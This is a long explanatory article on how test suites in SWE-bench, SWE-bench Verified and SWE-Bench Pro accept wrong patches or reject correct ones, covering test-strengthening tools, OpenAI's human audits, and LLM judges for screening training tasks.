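Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the tests, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from automated program repair, an older field in which software searched for code changes that made failing tests pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) mentions an early study that checked 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test set-up for the PHP programming language in which the patched PHP interpreter helped determine the results of its own tests.

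Those older tools could see the tests. Even when a coding agent cannot see them, training can still favour wrong fixes that pass.

### How a wrong patch passes

Tests often cover only one version of the problem. Yu and colleagues, who ran the UTBoost project, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts. Its function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue is a request for it to handle missing data. The original test blanks out both the x and y values in several rows and checks that the curve matches the one fitted without those rows.

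The reference fix drops every row in which x or y is missing. A patch from IBM's agent SWE-1.0 removes missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns then differ in length. When x and y are missing in the same rows, both methods give the same result, so the patch passes. Yu and colleagues added a test with seven rows and a single missing x value. The reference fix drops that row and fits a curve to the other six. The agent's patch is left with six x values and seven y values, so it stops with an error.

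| Missing values | Reference fix | Agent's patch | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y in the same rows | Uses the complete pairs | Uses the complete pairs | Original test |
| One x value | Uses the complete pairs | Stops with an error | UTBoost's test |
| One x value, and one y value in a different row | Uses the complete pairs | Pairs values from different rows | Neither test |

The last row follows from the agent's code. It is the worst of the three cases because the columns have equal lengths and the user gets a wrong curve without any warning.

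SWE-bench runs only the test files edited in the pull request that fixed the issue, so it can also accept wrong patches. One Django issue concerns an older format for session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. The agent CodeStory wrote an encoder that appears to be incompatible with Django's existing decoder for that format. One of Django's tests fails on this patch, but it is in a file that the pull request did not edit.

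Sometimes no test in the project covers the behavior that a wrong fix breaks. SymPy rejects geometric points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. An agent fixed this by turning off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates too. Another SymPy patch added an `except` clause with an error name that the code never defines. Python looks up the name only when an error reaches that clause, which never happened in the tests.

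### How often it happens

An early study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), examined 251 patches that SWE-bench had counted as successes for an agent based on GPT-4. It found that 31.08% had passed because of weak tests, and that for another 32.67% the solution was in the issue text or the comments below it.

Patches copied from the issue may be correct, but rewarding them in training would encourage copying. Solutions that appeared only in the comments would not have helped the agent, which normally sees only the issue.

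The agent's patches passed the tests for 112 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 22.4%. Aleithan and colleagues classified 25 of those patches as incorrect or incomplete. Excluding these patches and the tasks with leaked solutions reduced the score to 10.0%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 passing patches from three stronger agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all the developers' tests on each patch and compared the results with those for the reference fix. When a test gave a different result, they reran it 20 times to rule out flakiness. They ignored tests of coding conventions, such as those for stray spaces. Depending on the agent, between 7.2% and 8.4% of the passing patches broke something.

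Their tool PatchDiff then had a language model write tests that gave different results for the agent's patch and the reference fix. It found such a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that used to work | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the problem | 6 |
| Wrong: made a harmful change unrelated to the fix | 3 |
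| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

Half of the 22 wrong patches had also passed the full test suite. If the proportion of wrong patches is the same across all 260, about 74 are wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the full suite, although PatchDiff found no difference. Together, these two groups make up about 11% of all passing patches and inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

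This estimate is uncertain because many patches remain undecided. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. In one undecided case, Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure was attached to a drawing surface. The agent's patch leaves the surface out, so it is missing when the user reloads the figure, whereas the reference fix keeps it available. It is unclear from the issue which behaviour the user needs.

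### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers can judge such cases better than outside researchers, although they also consider more than the code's behaviour. In a study published in March 2026 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. The pull requests covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks and came from four versions of Claude and from GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the tests.

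The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which pull requests came from people. They accepted 68% of these fixes, although the projects had merged them all years before. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches. On average, the agents scored 24.2 points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests.

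That half is not a false-positive rate, because the maintainers could reject a patch for any of three main reasons:

- It did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code.
- Its code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

Behavioural tests should catch the first two faults but cannot detect the third. Code quality explains much of the difference between some models. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more that maintainers rejected only for code quality. GPT-5 did worse on code quality than the Claude models.

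Patches that do more than the issue asks are harder to classify. An extra safety check may be harmless, and keeping it is a matter of taste. But Wang, Pradel and Liu found a Django patch that fixed the bug and also repeated an unrelated line, which put duplicate entries in a list. A test could catch this wrong behaviour. In their sample, about five times as many patches differed from the reference fix by adding a change as by missing one.

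METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they would normally use. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for current agents.

### Adding tests

The simplest remedy is to run the project's full test suite, but this would have caught only half of the 22 wrong patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu identified by hand. Other researchers have therefore used language models to write new tests.

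For UTBoost, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o choose where to add tests and write many versions of them for each task, for about $1.60 per task. They ran these tests on the reference fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two people reviewed any disagreement. They found 36 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified. These counts cover only tasks with known weaknesses, so they are not error rates for the whole benchmarks.

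The new tests and the corrected parser reclassified 176 patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. This changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. An agent from Amazon had led the Verified leaderboard with 55%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%. After the correction, both had 53.6%.

UTBoost finds a weak test only if an agent has already submitted a patch that exposes it. *Mutation testing* doesn't need such a patch, because it deliberately puts errors into a program and checks whether any test fails. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, using a tool called PROBE. Some changes followed fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`. For others, a language model wrote the kind of mistake a programmer might make.

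In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered fix passed all the original tests. The model had seen the tests and was instructed to write changes likely to pass them, so this figure measures how many tasks have gaps in their tests, not how often agents make such mistakes. In a sample of 77 of these tasks, the most common cause of the gap was that the tests covered too few inputs.

PROBE then writes tests to close the gaps. In one Django task, the issue requires a change to the format of the text that the function `escape` produces. Another function, `urlize`, finds web addresses in this text, so the reference fix changes both functions. One agent changed only `escape` and passed, because the tests checked only that function's output. PROBE's new test runs both functions and checks the final address.

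The new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents that had previously passed, lowering the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. UTBoost, running on the same model, rejected 129. Only 14 patches were rejected by both, so each method missed most of what the other found.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, combine altered fixes with tests for relevant lines of code that no other test has run. Their tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents, or 19.8%. They also rejected passing patches on 97 of 150 tasks from *SWE-Bench Pro*, so harder tasks do not necessarily have stronger tests. (OpenAI's audit of that benchmark also lists low test coverage among its faults.)

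Both sets of tests lowered the scores of these five agents on SWE-bench Verified, but by very different amounts:

| Agent | Original tests | With PROBE's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
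| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

The share of wrong patches that pass the tests matters most for training, and it can be much higher than the share of passing patches that are wrong. The first agent in the table failed the original tests on 21.2% of tasks. Beyond those, PROBE's tests reject its patches on 6.4% of tasks and SWE-ABS's on 16.6%. If all these rejections are right and the original tests rejected no correct patches, between 23% and 44% of the agent's wrong patches passed the original tests. *J* from *Rate or Fate?* would then be between 0.56 and 0.77, high enough for training to work, though more slowly.

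The same calculation gives about 14% for the three agents that Wang, Pradel and Liu studied, though the methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. There is a reason to expect the share to rise as agents improve. A stronger agent submits fewer patches that fail obviously, so the tests miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They classed 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes, which typically handled the main case and missed unusual ones. They suggest that training on test results encourages shallow fixes. This is plausible, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards.

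### Why stronger tests can reject correct patches

SWE-ABS may lower scores more than PROBE because it finds more errors, but it may also reject more correct patches. Both methods use the reference fix as the standard of correctness, including any of its behaviour that the maintainers never intended.

In the duration library, the reference fix for "2h" still crashes on "45m", because that text contains no "h". Suppose a mutation tool produces a version of the fix that returns 45 for "45m". This version passes all three existing tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, so the tool adds a test requiring "45m" to raise an error, which the reference fix passes. An agent that fixed "2h" and also handled "45m" sensibly would now get no reward.

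In one pytest task, pytest crashed while displaying some values when a user had asked Python to treat certain text conversions as errors. The reference fix uses a safer display function and limits its output to 42 characters, although the issue mentions no limit and the function's default is 240. SWE-ABS generated a test that requires the output to be at most 42 characters, so the test would reject a correct patch that kept the default.

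SWE-ABS has a step for removing such requirements, but Yu, Cao and colleagues still found them in 53 of the 500 tasks when they checked the tests by hand. Their published results use corrected tests for those tasks. Excluding the 53 tasks instead reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django issue asks for a different way of passing a database password to another program. The reference fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches passed the original tests without this conversion. SWE-ABS rejects them with a test that uses a number as the password. Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords. A reviewer could call this test wide by the standard that Aggarwal and Hu proposed for fair tests.

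PROBE tries to filter out such tests by rewriting the reference fix without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or reordering conditions, and discarding any new test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model also looks for other tests that depend on the reference fix's implementation. These checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. Li, Xu and colleagues then inspected 66 of the rejected agent patches and considered the rejections justified, with at most one doubtful case.

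However, the rewritten versions all behave exactly like the reference fix, so they can't show whether a test would reject a correct patch that behaves differently. The "45m" test would pass on all of them, and only the language model's check might remove it.

A better check would use correct patches that other people or agents wrote independently. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting both how many faults a set of tests catches and how many valid patches it still accepts. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code, some by changing a different part of the program.

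Yu, Cao and colleagues propose using strengthened tests as a training signal but have not trained a model on them, so it is unknown whether the benefit of rejecting more wrong patches during training would outweigh the harm of also rejecting some correct ones.

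## Why people had to check the tasks: SWE-bench Verified and later audits

Every automatic check described so far depends on the reference fix, so a task can pass them all even if its tests reject every other correct fix. The scikit-learn test that requires an exact deprecation warning passes these checks because the maintainers' code issues that warning.

If fifty agents attempt a task and all of them fail, the tests may be unfair or the bug may be hard, and running more patches won't determine which. To find out, someone has to read the issue, think of other ways to resolve it and judge whether the tests would accept them. OpenAI brought in software engineers to do this in 2024 and twice more in 2026.

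### The 2024 annotation campaign

OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers how well a model can do software engineering on its own. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in this framework and worried mainly about false negatives, because unfair tests make a model look less capable than it is.

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team to have 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark's 2,294. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully and used them as an entrance test. Candidates got detailed feedback on their answers and had to pass to take part. The developers had time to get to know each of the 12 projects' codebases and did not have to be experts on them.

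Three developers labelled each task separately. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to open the original pull request and look through the relevant code before starting. To rate the issue, they imagined an experienced engineer who has the code and the issue text but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They were not allowed to follow links or read the comments below the issue, since the agent sees neither. To rate the tests, they studied the reference fix and the test patch and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3:

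| Severity | The issue | The FAIL_TO_PASS tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | They accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible reading | They accept most correct solutions but may reject unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

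Annotators had to justify each rating in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer, reported any other major problems and rated their own confidence. The scikit-learn task was a worked example, rated 2 for its issue and 3 for its tests.

OpenAI then took the worst of the three annotators' ratings on each scale. It removed a task if either rating was 2 or 3, or if an annotator reported another major problem. This rule flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. About nine in ten of those removed were flagged for their tests, and at least 31% of all tasks were flagged for both faults.

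About 540 tasks remained. For the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many as possible of those rated as taking more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

### The price of keeping the worst label

Removing a task whenever any one of three annotators flags it discards many good tasks. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 20% of good tasks, independently of the others. The rule then discards 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of good tasks. It also catches far more faulty tasks than a single annotator would. If each annotator independently misses 40% of faulty tasks, all three miss only 0.4³, or about 6%.

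| Rule | Good tasks discarded | Faulty tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 20% | 40% |
| Majority of three | 10% | 35% |
| Worst of three labels | 49% | 6% |

OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict. A strict filter is reasonable for a benchmark, because 500 sound tasks are more useful than 1,000 doubtful ones. It is less clearly right for training, where discarding a task also wastes the work of building its environment.

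The annotators disagreed a lot. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the labels that OpenAI had published. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before they rely on a set of labels. On whether a task was acceptable (0 or 1) or not (2 or 3), alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.21 or 0.24 for the issues (the paper gives both figures).

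Oliva and colleagues then tried the procedure themselves on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience. They spent a week studying OpenAI's labels, then seven weeks labelling, with two people on each task and regular meetings to discuss disagreements. Alpha was below 0.67 every week, ranging from 0.24 to 0.46 for issues and from just below zero to 0.39 for tests.

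The annotators agreed most about the tests when many tasks came from pydantic, a project the group had already discussed at length. They agreed least on SQLGlot, which they knew too little about. Oliva and colleagues concluded that large-scale labelling is impractical without people who actively work on each project.

SWE-bench Verified still has value despite the low agreement between annotators. A task got in only if all three annotators accepted it, so their disagreements mostly excluded good tasks. However, the 6% in the table is based on the assumption that annotators make independent mistakes, and three people new to a project can easily overlook the same problem.

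### Fairer tasks or easier ones?

In 2024, using Agentless, the best open-source agent program at the time, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI took this as evidence that the original benchmark had underestimated models. The remaining tasks were also somewhat easier, which could also have raised the score. Annotators had expected 22.2% of the tasks in the original sample to take more than an hour, compared with 9% (45 of 500) of the selected tasks.

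The shift toward shorter tasks explains little of the increase. If GPT-4o solved none of the longer tasks, it must have solved 20.6% of the shorter ones to reach 16% overall. At the same rates, it would have scored 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified. This calculation doesn't account for changes among the shorter tasks, where the share of very quick fixes may also have grown.

OpenAI checked whether scores rose on SWE-bench Verified only because it contained more easy tasks. It compared scores within each of four difficulty bands, averaged over several agent programs. If easier tasks were the only reason, scores within each band would have stayed the same, as they roughly did with SWE-bench Lite, whose creators had selected easier tasks on purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the tasks.

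The comparison shows that a change in the mix of easy and hard tasks does not by itself explain the higher scores, but it does not show that the removed tasks were impossible. OpenAI had told annotators that if an issue was too vague to solve, they could rate its difficulty as though someone had clarified it. The difficulty bands therefore leave out the work of interpreting an unclear request. Removing vague but solvable tasks would raise the scores within every band, just as removing impossible ones would.

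The time estimates are also rough. In a small METR experiment, engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete four tasks rated at under 15 minutes (cited in Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Epoch AI).

GPT-4o's two scores also suggest that it could solve some of the tasks that OpenAI removed. If it had failed all of the removed 68.3%, its 16% on the full benchmark would correspond to about 50% on the rest, but it scored 33.2%. If the annotated sample and the final 500 were both representative, it solved about 8% of the removed tasks. The removed tasks were much harder for the model to pass, but some were good tasks that the strict rule excluded, or bad ones that it passed by a lucky guess or from memory.

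The filter also changed the kind of work the benchmark covers. Brand and Denain cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the 500 tasks as bug fixes and 9% as feature requests. They attribute this partly to selecting merged pull requests with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and partly to the annotators, who removed loosely described tasks that might have been solvable with more context. A training set filtered the same way would give a model little practice at building features.

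### Faults that three annotators missed

The pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` is in SWE-benchVerified, so all three of its annotators rated its tests 0 or 1, even though the instructions had warned them to look for this problem. Opening the pull request first may have made such names seem natural to them.

Annotators were even less likely to catch tests that accept wrong patches. OpenAI's main questions covered only whether an issue was clear and whether its tests would reject good solutions. Annotators could report a test that was too lenient as another major problem, but the rating scale didn't prompt them to look for one. This helps explain why researchers later found so many weak tests in a benchmark that people had checked.

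The first estimates of how many faulty tasks remained were low. Brand and Denain put the share at 5% to 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, inspected 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark was faulty. Applying the rate also to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved raised the total to 10%.

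Maintainers had merged every fix in the benchmark, which the SWE-bench paper mentions as another reason for confidence. But the maintainers had approved the code for their project and had no reason to ask whether an outsider could have written code that passed its tests from the issue alone.

OpenAI reviewed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified again in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

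OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because models failed them. Unfair tests make models fail, so faulty tasks are more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. At least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, since the audit found 82. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks were also faulty, the total would be about 20%.

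Even the minimum is well above Brand and Denain's range. Part of the difference comes from the number of suspect tasks, and the rest from how often reviewers judged them faulty. If OpenAI's engineers had also found fault with 35% of their 138 tasks, they would have counted 48, just under 10% of the benchmark, which matches the top of the earlier range.

Chance probably doesn't explain all of that gap, since 14 faulty tasks in a sample of 40 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain were not lenient, either. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. More likely, six or more engineers noticed problems that a smaller review missed. The engineers may also have been readier to find fault. OpenAI describes no comparison group of tasks that o3 had solved, so we can't tell how often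 the same reviewers would have criticised ordinary tasks.

Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. OpenAI's description was therefore too strong. However, the model probably passed some of those tasks from memory, as OpenAI suspected GPT-5.2 had done when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A high score therefore does not show that the tasks are fair.

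### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The data company Scale AI had built that benchmark with people involved at almost every stage, including setting up the environments, checking the tests and writing the requirements.

GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the added requirements and interface descriptions, and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. *SWE-Bench Pro* attributes the drop to false negatives, but the extra text also specifies design decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects.

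*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), posted on the discussion site LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the required behaviour. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

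In another task, from a project called flipt, the tests require a wrong answer. The original programmer had made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests pass only if the program returns false when it checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4. The maintainers corrected this later, but the benchmark uses the earlier version, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. No automatic check based on the reference fix could have found the error, because the reference fix contains it too.

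A commenter who had audited the entire set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

OpenAI published its own audit in July 2026. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on the instructions, the tests and records of models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

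In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, examined each task several times, with access to the repository and its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. They judged it from the problem statement, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation, which had lasted five months (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

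The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%. The engineers also gave more tasks multiple labels. OpenAI regards the agents' review as more conservative, but there is no answer key to show which review is more accurate.

Both figures leave out faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and tests that are too lenient produce few failures. This may be why lenient tests were prominent in the random sample of 100 tasks but accounted for a minority of the faults in OpenAI's audit.

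As with SWE-bench Verified, models could still pass some of the tasks called "broken". The best model scored 80.3%, which leaves 144 failures, so it passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers had called broken. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. But even if the model passed all 69 or so tasks whose main fault was low test coverage, it also passed at least 36 with other main faults.

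The rates from these reviews are not directly comparable, because the reviewers started from differently chosen tasks:

| Review | Benchmark | How the tasks were chosen | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | SWE-bench | At random | 68.3% of 1,699 | About 68%, by a deliberately strict rule |
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Five leading submissions all failed | 35% of 40 | 5% to 10%, extrapolated |
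| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | o3 failed at least sometimes | 59.4% of 138 | At least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, agents | SWE-Bench Pro | Automatic filter | 70% of 286 | At least 27.4% |
| OpenAI, July 2026, engineers | SWE-Bench Pro | Automatic filter | 87% of 286 | At least 34.1% |

SWE-Bench Pro was not necessarily worse than SWE-bench Verified. Its reference fixes average 107 lines across four files, and tests for a larger change can depend on more details that the task description leaves out. The engineers who audited it also looked for lenient tests and misleading descriptions, which OpenAI's earlier categories did not cover.

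Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its findings from the 2026 audits without each task's label. He wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail showing what reviewers checked and removed, and a separate score on any cleaner subset. This information would also help with training, because a developer who knows only that 30% of a collection is broken cannot tell which tasks to remove. OpenAI did release all its annotations and the rubric in 2024, which let Oliva and colleagues measure how much the annotators disagreed.

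### The cost of checking training data by hand

Oliva and colleagues estimate that the 2024 campaign took about 2,265 hours of engineers' time. That is 80 minutes per task, split among three annotators, or about four and a half hours for each task in the final benchmark. Their own labelling took 882 hours for 840 tasks, with only two annotators per task. Each annotator spent 20 to 40 minutes on a task, and switching to a new project could take another two hours. All the annotators reported burnout.

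Manually labelling the 807,693 environments in SWE-Universe at 80 minutes per task would take more than a million hours, or about 540 people working full time for a year. Oliva and colleagues estimate that manual labelling costs around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, labelling the 45,320 environments in OpenSWE would cost $4.5 million, five times what they cost to build.

People can still estimate the quality of a training set that is too large for them to clean. By reviewing 200 randomly chosen tasks, annotators could estimate the share of faulty ones to within about 7 percentage points in roughly 270 hours, although their disagreements would add some uncertainty. The sample would have to include tasks that models already solve, because lenient tests do harm when they accept wrong solutions. Developers have used language models to decide which of the other hundreds of thousands of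 tasks to keep.

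## Screening training tasks with models instead of people

At three human reviews per task, screening the 807,693 tasks in SWE-Universe would take 2.4 million reviews. Models are far cheaper. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna judges a task's issue and tests for about one cent, so screening the whole collection would cost around $8,000. Establishing whether its verdicts are good enough to train on is harder.

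### Qwen's quality judge

Chen and colleagues built a *quality judge* for SWE-Universe, and *The Verification Horizon* describes its development. The judge is itself an agent. It gets the issue, the environment, the test script and sometimes the reference fix, and it can read files and run commands before it answers two questions:

- *Instruction clarity*: is the issue clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt? The judge uses a scale from 0 to 3, much like the one OpenAI gave its annotators.
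- *Test alignment*: do the tests check what the issue asks for? The judge can answer that they match the issue, are stricter than it or are more lenient.

Some faults are obvious. One issue consists of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another is a request for code to delete a dataset, but the test passes only if the output message includes the original programmer's typo.

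The Qwen Team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. *Precision* is the share of the tasks the judge accepted that people had also accepted. *Recall* is the share of the tasks people accepted that the judge accepted too. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). Each verdict is a majority vote over several runs:

| Judge | Clarity: precision | Recall | F1 | Alignment: precision | Recall | F1 |
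|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, 3 votes | 97.3% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-Max, 5 votes | 97.2% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 72.7% | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen-Max, 3 votes | 95.5% | 92.2% | 93.8% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| The same, with worked examples | 100% | 85.7% | 92.3% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| The same, with examples and the reference fix | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% | 75.9% | 87.2% | 81.2% |

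Alignment is harder to judge because the agent has to understand the issue, work out from the source code what the tests cover, and compare the two, which may differ in only a single detail. SPICE, Oliva and colleagues' automatic labeller, shows a similar gap, with accuracy that Aggarwal and Hu cite as 87.3% on issue clarity and 68.5% on tests.

Giving the judge the reference fix helps it recognise good tests, but also leads it to accept more bad ones. The percentages fit a set in which people had approved the tests of 47 tasks. On that basis, the judge accepted 47 tasks without the fix, 37 of them correctly, and 54 with it, 41 of them correctly. The fix therefore added four good tasks and three bad ones. F1 rose, but so did the share of accepted tasks with mismatched tests, from 21% to 24%. A developer with plenty of tasks might prefer to withhold the fix from the judge.

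With so few tasks, one different verdict changes the recall by two points, so the table is weak evidence for ranking the set-ups. The Qwen Team does not give the size of the labelled set or the number of tasks with mismatched tests, so the share of faulty tests that the judge caught is unknown. It also reports no comparison between the judge and people on a large sample of the tasks the judge later screened.

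### How many faulty tasks judges catch

Badertdinov and colleagues tested how well models detect unclear issues, using OpenAI's labels for 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Their best prompt caught 40% of the issues flagged under OpenAI's strict rule. With a simpler prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 16% and Gemini 3 Pro caught 5%.

When Badertdinov and colleagues added the reference fix and the tests to the simpler prompt, the share of unclear issues that their main judge caught fell from 24% to 10%, probably because an issue looks clearer when its solution is shown. They used the expanded prompt anyway because it wrongly flagged only about 1% of clear issues. In production, three models had to accept each issue, and this step removed 20% of the tasks that reached it.

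These low catch rates are partly due to the labels. Under OpenAI's rule, only one person had to object, so people also disagreed about many of the missed cases. The Qwen judge passed no unclear issues in two of its set-ups, but its published examples are much more obvious cases.

Letting the judge explore the repository does not guarantee better verdicts. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compares several judges of test quality, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Here F1 measures how well they find *faulty* tests in Python tasks:

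| Judge | F1 | Good tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no exploration | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Code, exploring the repository | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| Codex, exploring the repository | 43.6% | 4.6% |
| SPICE | 75.8% | 23.9% |
| ExLabel | 79.4% | 21.1% |

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* introduces ExLabel, a method that looks up lessons a model has drawn from earlier human labels. In one Django task, the programmer must deprecate a feature called `length_is`, and the test requires an exact warning message that the issue doesn't give. Human annotators rejected the test. The model first accepted it, then rejected it after retrieving the lesson that tests should not impose details the issue leaves open. The model had the same evidence about the task both times, so it had initially lacked the annotators' standard for a fair test.

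The comparison somewhat favours ExLabel because the benchmark includes only tasks on which all annotators agreed, and the researchers had removed those where people accepted an unstated error message. In seven other programming languages, ExLabel's F1 was only 40.0%, and it rejected 30.1% of good tasks.

### Beam's validation steps

*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes a longer series of checks. Beam is an open-weight model, for which its developers cut a pool of several million training tasks of all kinds to nearly one million. The software tasks went through these steps:

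1. The verifier runs before and after the reference fix and must fail, then pass. The team repeats the check through the grading system that it uses in training.
2. Models review the issue, the tests, the reference fix and the test command. The team has repairable issues rewritten and reviews them again.
3. A stricter review, without the reference fix, asks whether an agent could determine every tested requirement, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete patch could pass.
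4. An *ambiguity judge* looks for reasonable readings of the issue that the tests reject. Where practical, it writes a solution based on such a reading and runs the tests on it.
5. A *verifier-strength judge* lists the requirements before it sees the hidden tests or the reference fix. It then checks whether a test covers each one, and tries to write incomplete patches that pass.

The last two judges can support an objection with a patch that the tests wrongly reject or accept. Such a patch is stronger evidence than an opinion about the test code, although someone still has to decide whether the patch is a correct fix.

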